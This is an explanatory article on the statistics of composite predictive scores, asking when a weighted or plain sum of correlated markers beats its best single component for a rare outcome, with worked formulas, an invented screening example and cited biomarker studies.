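# Do composite scores beat their best single component when the parts are correlated and the outcome is rare?

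## What is compared, and the terms needed

A composite score turns several measurements into one number. Hospitals add up points for age, pulse and blood results to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and companies that build AI systems average the results of many tests into one grade for a model. A composite may not predict better than the best single measurement inside it, even though its appeal is that several measurements hold more information than one.

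Suppose a health service wants to find which of 100,000 adults will develop a rare disease in the coming year. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, so 100 of them will get it. A nurse grades everyone from 0 to 100 on each of five warning signs: weight loss, fatigue, poor appetite, night sweats and a fast resting pulse. The signs tend to occur together, since someone who barely eats will lose weight and feel tired. Of the five, weight loss best predicts who will get the disease. Should the service add up all five grades or use weight loss alone?

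The case and its figures are invented, and they are simpler than real data. The figures assume that the grades on every sign follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that every pair of signs is equally correlated, both in the people who will fall ill and in the people who will stay well.

### The terms

Each of the five signs is a *component*, one of the measures that go into a composite. Medical papers mostly call it a "marker" or "predictor". The *composite* is the single score obtained by applying a stated rule to the components. Here the rule is plain addition, so the composite runs from 0 to 500. A different rule would give a different composite from the same five signs. A score usually comes with a cutoff. In *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, for example, the composite is one function of several biomarkers, and a person counts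 as diseased when the result exceeds the cutoff.

An *event* is one occurrence of the outcome that the score should predict, such as one person falling ill. In the example, 100 of the 100,000 adults fall ill. The *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of cases in which the event occurs, 0.1% here.

Suppose the service uses weight loss alone and sets the cutoff so that 5% of the people who will stay well, or 4,995 out of 99,900, fall above it. That 5% is the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-events that the service flags. The *sensitivity* is the share of events that it flags, which is 26% here because this cutoff catches 26 of the 100 future patients. A lower cutoff would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff.

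The *AUC*, the area under that curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who will fall ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who will not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. Weight loss has an AUC of 0.76, fatigue and poor appetite 0.69 each, and night sweats and pulse 0.66 each. The AUC depends only on how people are ranked, so dividing everyone's score by 100 doesn't change it.

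The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. The service flags 5,021 people by weight loss and 26 of them fall ill, about 0.5%, or 1 in 190. This value is low mostly because the base rate is low, and the base rate is a property of the population, not the test. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a prenatal screening procedure for chromosomal abnormalities. The same procedure has a positive predictive value of about 2% among 20-year-old mothers, where the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 34% among 42-year-olds, where the base rate is 1 in 38.

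Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease who test positive, and positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive test who have the disease. People often confuse the two. The PSA test, the usual blood test for prostate cancer, is positive in about 86% of patients who have the cancer. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* opens with the mistake of concluding that a positive result therefore almost certainly means cancer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that sensitivity is calculated backward from the outcome, while predictive value is calculated forward from the prediction. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value.

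Accuracy, the share of people a rule classifies correctly, is close to useless for an event this rare, because a rule that flags nobody classifies 99.9% of people correctly.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUC measures how well a score separates events from non-events, whatever the base rate. Some researchers also distrust the AUC for rare events, because a respectable value can accompany a tiny positive predictive value. The weight-loss grade, for example, has an AUC of 0.76 and a hit rate of 1 in 190. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the mistake is to treat the AUC as a measure of usefulness, and that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. That seems right, and it means both figures describe the grade correctly.

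*Correlation* describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Every pair of signs in the case has a correlation of 0.5. So a person with a high fatigue grade tends to have a high weight-loss grade too, but there are many exceptions, because each grade accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

### Composite predictors and composite outcomes

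"Composite" has a second meaning in medicine, and a search for "composite" and "rare events" will mostly turn up that one. A composite *outcome* combines several kinds of event into one. Martin, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes*, give the example of patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19. A model might predict "clinical deterioration", defined as going on a ventilator, entering intensive care or dying. The sum of five warning signs instead combines the predictors, and the outcome is a single disease.

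One reason researchers pool outcomes is that each kind of event may be rare. Counting any of them raises the base rate, so a study needs fewer patients, but pooling loses information. A composite of death and rehospitalization normally treats the two as equal, as *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* points out, though few patients would. Martin and colleagues consider a composite outcome suitable only when the doctor would do the same thing whichever event was coming, and they advise caution even then.

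Pooling events can cause a worse problem, which *Composite outcomes in clinical prediction modeling* (Dash, Goodacre and Sutton, 2022) calls the "composite outcome fallacy". A predictor can be strongly associated with one of the pooled events and have the opposite association with another. Suppose very frail patients are more likely to die but less likely to receive a ventilator. A model that learned mostly from the deaths would then direct ventilators to the patients least likely to benefit from them.

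A "multi-component endpoint" looks even more like a composite score. The FDA, the American drug regulator, uses this term when a trial combines several results within each patient into one overall rating. In trials of islet-cell transplants for type 1 diabetes, for example, a patient may count as a responder only with a normal HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and no further episodes of low blood sugar. Although this rating combines several parts, it is the outcome the treatment is meant to achieve and is not used to predict anything.

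A composite and a single component have to be compared on how well they predict the same event, because changing the event can change which component is best.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Is the composite better than the best sign?" can mean at least three things: whether the best possible combination of the five signs could beat weight loss alone, whether their plain sum does, and whether the gain would justify grading the other four signs. The answers can differ, as they do in the invented case.

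| Score | Future patients caught, of 100 | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss alone | 26 | 0.76 | 0.52% |
| Sum of the five signs | 24 | 0.74 | 0.48% |
| Best possible combination | 27 | 0.77 | 0.54% |

All three rows use a cutoff that flags 5% of the people who stay well.

**The best possible combination.** No single marker can beat the best possible combination of markers, and this can be proved without collecting data. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, showed that the ideal score is the probability of disease given all the markers together. Its ROC curve is the highest at every point, so no other way of combining the same markers catches more events at any false-positive rate. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests. To see why it holds, suppose the service can accept 4,995 false alarms.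 Each pattern of grades (80 for weight loss, 40 for fatigue and so on) is shared by some future patients and some people who will stay well, so flagging everyone with that pattern catches some events and adds some false alarms. The service catches the most events by flagging the pattern with the most events per false alarm, then the next best, until it reaches the limit. This ranks the patterns in the same order as the probability of disease. A rule that uses weight loss alone cannot catch more events within the same limit.

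The best combination does at least as well as weight loss alone because using weight loss and ignoring the rest is one of the possible combinations. This result is therefore little evidence for composites. In the invented case, the best combination counts weight loss four times and fatigue and appetite once each, leaves out night sweats and pulse, and finds one more patient than weight loss alone.

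The theorem also assumes knowledge of the true joint distribution, meaning how often each pattern of grades occurs among future patients and among everyone else. Nobody knows this distribution, so researchers estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee no longer holds. *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* (Reunanen, 2004) explains that extra measurements would never hurt the optimal rule if the full distributions were known, but that a rule learned from limited data tends to be most accurate when it uses only some of the measurements.

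The sum of the five grades is one fixed rule, and no theorem guarantees that it will beat its best component. It catches two fewer patients than weight loss alone, because it counts all five signs equally, which gives the four weaker ones most of the influence. If those four signs were slightly better, with AUCs of 0.71 for two of them and 0.69 for the others, the sum would catch 27 patients and outperform weight loss. Nobody could tell which case applies from the list of signs alone.

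*A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* explains that when neither of two models is the true one, their ROC curves can cross, and each model then does better in a different range of risk. A composite could therefore beat the best sign at a loose cutoff but lose to it at the strict cutoff that the service's resources allow.

Answering the question about the sum requires data on that sum and on the *best single component*. This is the component that predicts the event best on its own, chosen by a rule that the researchers fix before they see the test data. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, calculate what a combination could achieve if an assumed distribution were exactly true, and treat sampling variation as a further problem. Such a calculation can show that a composite cannot beat the best single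 component, but not that a composite somebody has built does beat it.

**The value of the gain.** If the service finds the best possible combination, it catches about one more patient per 100,000 adults at the same number of false alarms. To do so, the nurse has to grade fatigue and appetite in all 100,000. That may be worthwhile if the grading takes ten seconds and the disease is deadly but curable, but not if each extra sign requires a scan. The test tradeoff expresses the gain as the number of extra sets of measurements needed for each additional true positive.

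The same reasoning applies to a single patient. *Personalized Evaluation of Biomarker Value* describes a woman deciding whether to have a procedure on the arteries of her kidneys. Her age, weight and smoking history already give a prediction, so she should take a blood test only if it would improve that prediction enough to justify the cost.

False alarms also matter, and no statistic can determine how much weight to give them. Van Calster and colleagues show that a risk cutoff implies such a weight. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk of disease accepts up to nine false alarms for every true one. Flagging by weight loss produces about 190 false alarms for every patient it finds. That could be tolerable if a flag leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to surgery. The American Heart Association's *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Cardiovascular Disease* (2026)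 therefore lists statistical gain over the current risk model and clinical utility as separate things to review.

### Why rarity and correlation get in the way

Because the outcome is rare, even 100,000 people yield only 100 events, which is very little evidence for choosing between the scores. The sum and the weight-loss grade differ by two events, a gap that chance could easily produce or reverse. In a study of 10,000 people, the expected number of events is ten, and a fair test usually requires far more.

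When the signs are correlated, each added sign partly repeats information already in the weight-loss grade. This usually shrinks the possible gain, by an amount that a short formula can give. Correlation also means that the signs tend to be wrong at the same time. For example, a stomach bug raises the grades for weight loss, fatigue and appetite in someone who will never get the disease, and adding the grades then compounds the error instead of averaging it out.

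## How much correlated parts can add

How much a composite can improve on its best component depends on how well each component predicts the outcome alone and how strongly the components correlate. For normally distributed scores, a formula gives the exact gain.

A component's *separation* is the difference in average score between cases with the outcome and cases without it, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). In the invented example, future patients average one standard deviation higher on weight loss than everyone else, so weight loss has a separation of 1. Fatigue and poor appetite each have a separation of 0.7, and night sweats and pulse each have a separation of 0.6.

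If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, a separation of d gives

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two randomly drawn people, and the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as one score does. For weight loss this gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76. At a 5% false-positive rate the sensitivity is Φ(d − 1.645), because 5% of non-events lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above their own average.

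### The best possible weights

Suppose a composite is a weighted sum of k components, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two groups' mean composite scores is the sum of each weight times its component's separation. The composite's variance is the sum of the squared weights plus, for each pair of different components, twice the product of their two weights and their correlation. The composite's separation is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

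If s is the list of separations and R is the correlation matrix, the weights that maximize this ratio are proportional to R⁻¹s, and the composite's separation d satisfies d² = sᵀR⁻¹s. Multiplying by the inverse, R⁻¹, discounts each component for whatever the others already contain.

When every pair of the k components has the same correlation r, the inverse reduces to a subtraction. Each component's weight is its separation minus r/(1 + (k − 1)r) times the sum of all the separations. In the invented case, the five separations add up to 3.6 and r is 0.5, so 0.6 is subtracted from each. That leaves 0.4 for weight loss, 0.1 each for fatigue and appetite, and zero for night sweats and pulse, which gives the earlier weights of four, one and one.

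No other rule for combining the components would rank people better than this weighted sum. If the components have the same spreads and correlations in events as in non-events, the squared terms in the two bell curves cancel. The log odds of disease then equal the weighted sum plus a constant, so the sum ranks people in the same order as McIntosh and Pepe's ideal score.

With two components, whose separations are a and b, the formula becomes

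d² = (a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²)

and the weights are proportional to a − rb and b − ra. The same equation is easier to interpret in another form:

d² = a² + (b − ra)²/(1 − r²)

The first term is what component one achieves alone. The product ra is the separation component two would have if it separated the groups only through its correlation with component one. Component two adds to the composite only if b differs from ra.

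Bansal and Pepe worked an example with two blood markers, using starting values from CA-125, a marker for ovarian cancer. Each marker has a separation of 0.742, which gives an AUC of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 18.3% at a 5% false-positive rate. They published the sensitivity for uncorrelated markers, and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

| Score | AUC | Events caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
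|---|---|---|
| One marker alone | 0.70 | 18.3% |
| Best combination, correlation 0 | 0.77 | 27.6% |
| Best combination, correlation 0.5 | 0.73 | 21.5% |
| Best combination, correlation 0.8 | 0.71 | 19.4% |

Bansal and Pepe were surprised by how little even an uncorrelated second marker adds. A second marker that is as good as the first, and uncorrelated with it apart from their shared link to the disease, detects about nine more of every 100 cancers. If its AUC is only 0.60, it detects two more. An equally good second marker with a correlation of 0.8 to the first detects one more.

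Adding components improves the score, but correlation limits the gain. If k components each have separation a and every pair has correlation r, the best combination is their plain sum, which has separation a√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)). As k grows, this approaches but never exceeds a/√r. The next table starts from components with an AUC of 0.70.

| Number of components | AUC at r = 0 | AUC at r = 0.2 | AUC at r = 0.5 | AUC at r = 0.8 |
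|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

A composite of k components that correlate with each other at r has the same AUC as a composite of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent components. At a correlation of 0.5, ten components are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more brings that number closer to two but never above it.

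When components are uncorrelated, their squared separations add up, so even weak ones are useful. A simulation in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* uses 15 independent markers, the best of which has a separation of 0.7 (AUC 0.69). Three of the 15 are worthless and several others nearly so, but the ideal combination still has an AUC of 0.84. Adding a sixteenth marker with a separation of 0.6 raises that to 0.86. A plain sum of the 15 would have an AUC of 0.78, by the formula for sums below.

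Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, kept their simulated correlations at 0.4 or lower because they considered such values typical of non-genetic predictors in biomedical research. The right-hand columns of the table are therefore too pessimistic for much of medicine, although two tests of the same organ or skill can easily correlate at 0.8.

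Kundu and colleagues also found that whether correlation raises or lowers the AUC depends on what is held fixed. In one set of simulations, they fixed the distance between cases and controls at 0.5 standard deviations on one predictor and 1 on the other. The AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.770 as the correlation rose from −0.1 to 0.2, as the formula predicts. In another set, they fixed both adjusted odds ratios at 1.5, so a one-unit rise in either predictor multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 if the other predictor stayed the same. The AUC then rose from 0.639 at a correlation of −0.2 to 0.676 at 0.4, which seems to contradict the formula.

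The composite's AUC rises with correlation because the odds ratios are held fixed, which lets each predictor discriminate better on its own. If two predictors both raise the risk and tend to be high together, each one alone picks up part of the other's effect. The case and control averages that Kundu and colleagues report imply that the better single predictor had an AUC of about 0.59 at the low correlation and 0.65 at the high one. The composite's lead therefore shrank from about 0.05 to about 0.03, even though its own AUC rose. Whether correlation "improves discrimination" depends on which quantity the researchers held fixed.

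### When a plain sum beats the best component

The best weights have to come from data, which introduces errors of its own. Many composites skip the problem and use *unit weights*: equal weights for standardized components that all point the same way. (Adding up raw scores isn't quite the same, since a component with twice the spread then counts twice as much.)

The break-even point for such a sum follows from the same two ingredients. If the average separation of the k components is m, the sum moves the groups apart by km. Its variance is k, one for each component, plus k(k − 1)r for all the pairs. So the separation of the sum is

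m√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r))

and the sum beats the best component only if the average separation, divided by the best one, exceeds

√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

The pairs needn't have equal correlations for this, because only their average enters the variance. The best component is included in the average separation.

In the invented case, the threshold is √(3/5), or 0.77. The five signs have an average separation of 0.72 and the best sign has a separation of 1, so the sum does worse than the best sign alone. In the variant with slightly better signs, the average is 0.80 and the sum does better.

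For a composite of two uncorrelated components to beat the stronger one, the weaker must reach 41% of the stronger one's separation. At a correlation of 0.5 it must reach 73%, and at 0.8 it must reach 90%. The following table gives the average that the remaining components must reach when there are more than two components.

| Components in the sum | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
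| 2 | 41% | 55% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 31% | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 24% | 48% | 71% | 90% |

Adding components to a composite makes it much easier for the composite to beat its best single component when the components are independent, but makes almost no difference when they are correlated at 0.5 or more. The argument that a ten-part score must beat a single part because it has more parts assumes the components are independent, as in the first column.

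The margins are also narrow in terms of AUC. With five signs, a correlation of 0.5 and a best AUC of 0.76, the composite matches the best sign when the other four have an average AUC of about 0.69. It does worse at 0.68 and better at 0.70. A study would need a great many events to measure AUCs that precisely, so the formula's result will often be too close to call.

These formulas use the correlation between components within each group, measured separately among people with the event and people without it. Combining the groups raises the correlation a little, because people with the event tend to score higher on every component. In a simulation by Kundu and colleagues in which 20% of people had the event, a correlation of 0.2 within each group became 0.25 overall. When 1 person in 1,000 has the event, the difference is negligible. A researcher can therefore measure the correlation among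 people without the event before any events have occurred, but still needs events to estimate it among people who have them.

### Components that work by subtraction

The second component adds nothing when b = ra, because the term (b − ra)² in the formula for two components is then zero. In Bansal and Pepe's example with a correlation of 0.5, this happens when the second marker has an AUC of 0.60. The best weight for that marker is zero, even though it looks useful and would add a little if it were uncorrelated with the first.

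The gain is also positive when the second marker is worse than this, because the gain depends on a square. The best combination then gives that marker a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second marker with an AUC of 0.70 raises the combined AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. Adding one with an AUC of 0.50, which predicts no better than chance on its own, raises it by the same amount.

Statisticians call a component of this kind a suppressor. Suppose the nurse also grades how hard each person is trying to lose weight. Dieting is equally common among future patients and everyone else, so the dieting grade has a separation of zero. But it correlates with the weight-loss grade, say at 0.5, because dieters lose weight. Subtracting half the dieting grade from the weight-loss grade removes some of the weight loss unrelated to the disease. The AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.79, and the service catches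 31 future patients instead of 26, a bigger gain than the best combination of all five warning signs could offer.

The sign of the weight matters. If the service *added* the dieting grade to the weight-loss grade with equal weight, it would catch only 14. A committee that adds up everything related to the disease has no reason to include a suppressor, which doesn't predict the outcome on its own, and if it did include one, it would probably add it instead of subtracting it.

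Bansal and Pepe describe two practical settings where suppressors may arise. In the first, a laboratory value is the sum of an informative part and an uninformative part, as may be the case for PSA, which consists of a free and a bound form. If the laboratory can measure the uninformative part separately, subtracting it leaves the informative one. In the second, a person's marker level from some years ago may not predict disease, but subtracting it from today's level gives the rise, which may predict well. Researchers have proposed using the rise for both PSA and CA-125.

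Negative correlation also helps, because the components' errors tend to offset each other. If r is below zero and the second component's separation is zero or greater, b − ra cannot be zero. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, showed mathematically and with data that a marker negatively correlated with the main one can always raise the AUC, even if it predicts little on its own. At a correlation of −0.3, two markers from Bansal and Pepe's example would together reach an AUC of 0.81.

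Pinsky and Zhu also concluded that a positively correlated marker is unlikely to add much, even when it predicts well alone. But Bansal and Pepe stress that a highly correlated marker can add a lot, and *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* (Bansal, Kerr and Pepe, 2012) argues that correlation with the existing predictors can produce much bigger gains than independence. The formula is consistent with all these claims. Researchers usually shortlist markers that do well alone, and a shortlisted marker typically has a separation between ra and a, where the possible gain is small if r is large. The big gains come from markers with separations well below ra, which researchers have usually already excluded.

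Bansal and Pepe tested whether it helps to search through the discarded markers. They simulated 110 markers in 250 events and 250 non-events. When they paired only the ten best individual markers, the top AUC was 0.77. Testing every possible pair raised it to 0.94, because those pairs included a good marker with a poor one that correlated with it at 0.95.

The result reversed on real data. Bansal and Pepe used antibody measurements from 70 colon cancer patients and 70 controls, drew 100 markers at random, picked pairs using half of the people and checked them in the other half. Over 100 repetitions, the top pair from the broad search beat the top pair from the shortlist only 22% of the time. With so many pairs and so few people, most of the apparent suppressors were presumably flukes. The broad search won in 89% of repetitions after they enlarged the dataset 50-fold by copying everyone and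 adding slight random noise, but this is weak support because the 7,000 records still described 140 people. For a rare outcome, the result from the original data is more relevant.

### Correlation in one group only

So far the components have had the same correlation in events and non-events, but real components may not. For example, two markers may both be low in mild cases of a disease and both high in extensive cases, without rising and falling together in healthy people.

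Bansal and Pepe simulated the effect of correlation using their two markers, each with an AUC of 0.70. When the markers were uncorrelated among non-events, the best rule detected 27.6% of events if the markers were also uncorrelated among events, 34.9% if their correlation among events was 0.6, and 40.0% if it was 0.8. A healthy person seldom has high values on both markers by coincidence, so two high values are strong evidence of disease.

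In this situation, the best rule gives less weight to a high value on one marker when the other doesn't confirm it, so it is no longer a weighted sum. Bansal and Pepe found that weighted sums performed nearly as well as the best rule when the correlation among events was below 0.5 and the second marker had an AUC of at least 0.60, but did relatively poorly at higher correlations. When the second marker was useless alone, a fitted weighted sum did worse than the first marker by itself. Adding the product of the two markers as an extra term often helped considerably.

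For a plain sum at a strict cutoff, it matters a great deal which group has the correlation. The same two markers give these results:

| Correlation among events | Correlation among non-events | AUC of the sum | Events caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 12% |

When the markers are correlated among non-events, high totals by chance become common, so the cutoff has to be higher. The sum then catches only 12% of events, compared with 18% for either marker alone, even though its AUC of 0.73 is higher than theirs. Correlation among events spreads out their totals, which puts more events above the cutoff. Rare outcomes usually call for strict cutoffs, so comparing AUCs alone could lead to choosing the wrong score here.

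Events can also differ in kind. Bansal and Pepe modelled a disease with subtypes, where each marker detects only its own subtype. Combining markers produced modest gains, even when each was very sensitive to its subtype. Two markers that each detected 18.3% of events alone detected 29% together under the best rule and 24% under a weighted sum.

### Averaging out noise

The best argument for composites concerns measurement error. A single reading of anything is partly noise, and averaging several readings cancels some of it.

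Suppose half of the variation in the pulse grade comes from whatever people did in the last few minutes, such as climbing the stairs to the clinic, and half reflects lasting differences between them. Two readings taken at different times then correlate at 0.5. This figure is the *reliability* of one reading, the share of its variation that is stable. If the nurse adds up k readings, the stable part grows in step, so its variance is k²r. The momentary parts are independent and partly cancel, so their variance is only k(1 − r). The stable share of the total is therefore

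kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If one reading has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, the average of five 0.83 and the average of ten 0.91.

Prediction also improves if the disease is related to the stable part. Five readings raise the separation of the pulse grade from 0.6 to 0.77, and its AUC from 0.66 to 0.71. The separation is multiplied by √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)), as it is for any set of equally good components. Even unlimited readings would only raise the AUC to 0.73, because the average would then measure a person's lasting pulse perfectly, and lasting pulse is only a mediocre sign of this disease.

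Averaging does not cancel an error that the readings share. Suppose half of the stable variation in pulse is nervousness, because some people tense up whenever a nurse takes their wrist. The five readings still correlate at 0.5 and their average still has a reliability of 0.83, but part of what they all reliably measure is nervousness. If the nurse could vary the circumstances enough to make the nervousness independent from one reading to the next, the correlation would fall to 0.25, but the average of five would improve, reaching an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.71. A composite's high reported reliability can mean that its parts measure the right thing precisely or that they all repeat the same error.

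Even a little shared variation weakens a composite more as the number of components grows. Firpo, Boucher and Mulvihill (2014), in *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers*, wanted a blood test for pancreatic cancer, which about 4 people in 10,000 develop each year. They measured nine markers in 159 patients, 117 healthy people and 58 people with chronic inflammation of the pancreas. At a 5% false-positive rate, each marker alone caught between 17% and 75% of the cancers, with an average of 32%.

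They then simulated a panel of 40 markers of that average quality. The test is positive when seven or more markers exceed their individual cutoffs. A healthy person should have two such markers by chance and a patient about thirteen, so the groups hardly overlap. With uncorrelated markers, the panel caught at least 99% of cancers at a 1% false-positive rate.

Next they made the markers correlate by adding one shared random quantity to all of them. The panel's sensitivity fell to 94% at an average correlation of 0.05 and to 84% at 0.15. By the formula for equivalent numbers, 40 components are equivalent to about 14 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05, and to about 6 at 0.15. Yet two markers that correlate at 0.15 share only about 2% of their variation, so Firpo and colleagues reasonably described their own nine markers, whose correlations averaged 0.15 among patients, as not highly correlated.

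The 84% figure may be too high. If the markers are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.15 in both healthy people and patients, the best combination has a sensitivity of 70% at a 1% false-positive rate, and no rule for counting markers can exceed that. The published result seems possible only if the markers correlate less than that in healthy people. Firpo and colleagues call the correlation in healthy people "near zero" but later report an average of 0.12. They also note that their estimates could be too high because they had to fill in missing values, which made up more than a third of the data.

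Because the disease is rare, most positive results would be false even with the uncorrelated panel. About 40,000 of the roughly 100 million Americans over 50 develop the disease each year. Screening them all with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about a million false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of about 4%. If sensitivity fell from 99% to 84%, the panel would miss another 6,000 cancers a year.

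The simulated panel would still beat any single marker that Firpo and colleagues had. Their best one caught 75% of cancers at a 5% false-positive rate, or about 50% at a 1% rate if its values follow a bell curve. But the panel needs 31 more markers as good as the average of the existing nine. The markers would also have to work on early cancers, and more than half of the patients in the study had advanced disease. For the existing nine markers, the break-even formula gives roughly a tie between their plain sum and the best one alone.

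## Building the composite and choosing the component to beat

Researchers have to estimate separations and correlations from a sample, and every choice they make by looking at who had the event makes the chosen score look better than it is. This applies to the weights of the composite and also to the choice of the component it has to beat. The remedy is to settle as much as possible before looking, in this order:

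1. Fix the event and the use of the score.
2. Orient every component the same way, so that a higher value means a higher risk.
3. Standardize the components.
4. Choose the combining rule.
5. Name the rival component, or fix a rule for picking it.
6. Hold out data that play no part in building either score.

### Outcome, direction and scale

The definition of the outcome needs a time window, because a marker's accuracy can depend on how soon the diagnosis follows the test. Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues (2003), in *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, used stored blood from a trial of American doctors, 429 of whom were diagnosed with prostate cancer within 12 years and 1,640 of whom were not. In their model, the PSA level had an AUC of about 0.89 for cancers diagnosed one year after the blood sample and 0.67 for those diagnosed 12 years after it.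 A composite and the component it is compared with must therefore be tested over the same window. Whether to compare them by AUC or at a strict cutoff depends on how the score will be used.

Each component's direction should come from prior knowledge. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, advises dropping any component whose direction is unknown. Learning the direction from the data is risky when events are few, because a component with a true separation of 0.2 will point the wrong way in 19% of samples with 20 events. Some components have to be subtracted. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted how happy people were in their relationships from how often they made love minus how often they argued. Among 27 people, this difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness, though neither rate was a significant predictor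 alone.

Standardizing means subtracting a component's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Dawes gives the example of graduate applicants with test scores from 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3 to 4. Adding the raw numbers would in effect ignore the grades. The averages and standard deviations should come from the data used to build the score, and the builder has to store them to score later patients, who arrive one at a time.

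Skewed components may need more than this. Dawes recounts a study in which Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby then fitted a linear model to each officer's judgments and found that 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models. Many of the ratios were highly skewed. When Goldberg rescaled them to follow a bell curve and repeated the analysis, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

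### The combining rules

| Rule | Estimated from the events | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unit weights | Nothing, if the directions are known | Components of similar quality |
| Regression weights | One weight per component | Many events per component |
| Penalized regression | One weight per component, held back by a penalty | A moderate number of events |
| Weights that maximize the AUC | One weight per component | Many events, and doubts about the usual regression model |
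| Latent factor score | Nothing | The event depends on what the components share |
| Any part positive | At most a cutoff per component | Components that detect different kinds of event, each with very few false positives |

"Any part positive" is the easiest rule to misuse. Five independent tests that each have a false-positive rate of 1% will together flag 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) of the people who stay well. In the invented rare-disease example, that would be about 4,900 false alarms instead of the 1,000 from a single test. Each test would need a false-positive rate of 0.2% to keep the combined rate at 1%.

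Correlation reduces this effect a little, because more of the false alarms fall on the same people. With the five warning signs, which correlate at 0.5, the combined false-positive rate is about 4.0%, and the rule catches 19 of the 100 future patients. A service willing to accept that rate would catch 23 by lowering the cutoff for weight loss alone. The composite seems to double the yield only when compared with weight loss at a 1% false-positive rate, which catches 9.

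More elaborate rules, which join several cutoffs with "and" and "or", can do better than this. Etzioni and colleagues used a computer to search for combinations of total PSA and the share of PSA in its free form, which tends to be lower in men with cancer. One of the resulting rules flags a man if his total is above 1 and his free share is below 10%, or if his total is above 3 and his free share is below 15%. In the full dataset, this rule and the conventional one, a total above 4, each caught 34.3% of the cancers, but the new rule had a false-positive rate of 5.9%, compared with 8.8% for the conventional rule. This comparison is biased toward the new rule because data from two-thirds of those men were used to select it.

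A latent factor score assumes that one unseen quantity lies behind all the components, and it gives the most weight to those that reflect this quantity best. The weights are set without using the outcome, so a shortage of events cannot distort them. But the shared quantity may be an error the components have in common, like the nervousness in the pulse readings. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, points out that two intelligence tests may correlate partly because both require people to read instructions. He calculates that a correlation of 0.71 between two measures could arise because each correlates at 0.84 with the thing it should measure, or because they share a method and neither measures that thing at all. In the invented case every pair of signs has the same correlation, so a factor score would weight them equally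 and match the plain sum.

Regression here usually means logistic regression, which models the log odds of the event as a weighted sum. Cai, Longton and Pepe (2006), in *Combining predictors for classification using the area under the receiver operating characteristic*, instead chose the weights that gave the highest AUC. In their simulations, the two methods did about equally well when the logistic model was correct. Maximizing the AUC did far better on a set of protein measurements that the logistic model didn't fit, but it still estimates every weight from the events.

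### The case for equal weights

Dawes compared equal weights with regression weights that he or others had tested on new cases. The last two columns give the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Prediction | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
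| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression weights clearly predicted better than equal weights with 78 people per predictor. They did slightly worse with nine, and worse by a larger margin in the faculty ratings, where half the sample was used to estimate the weights, about 18 people per predictor. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to overtake equal weights. These results roughly agree, though three datasets can't establish a threshold. For a rare outcome, the relevant count is the number of events, because non-events are plentiful.

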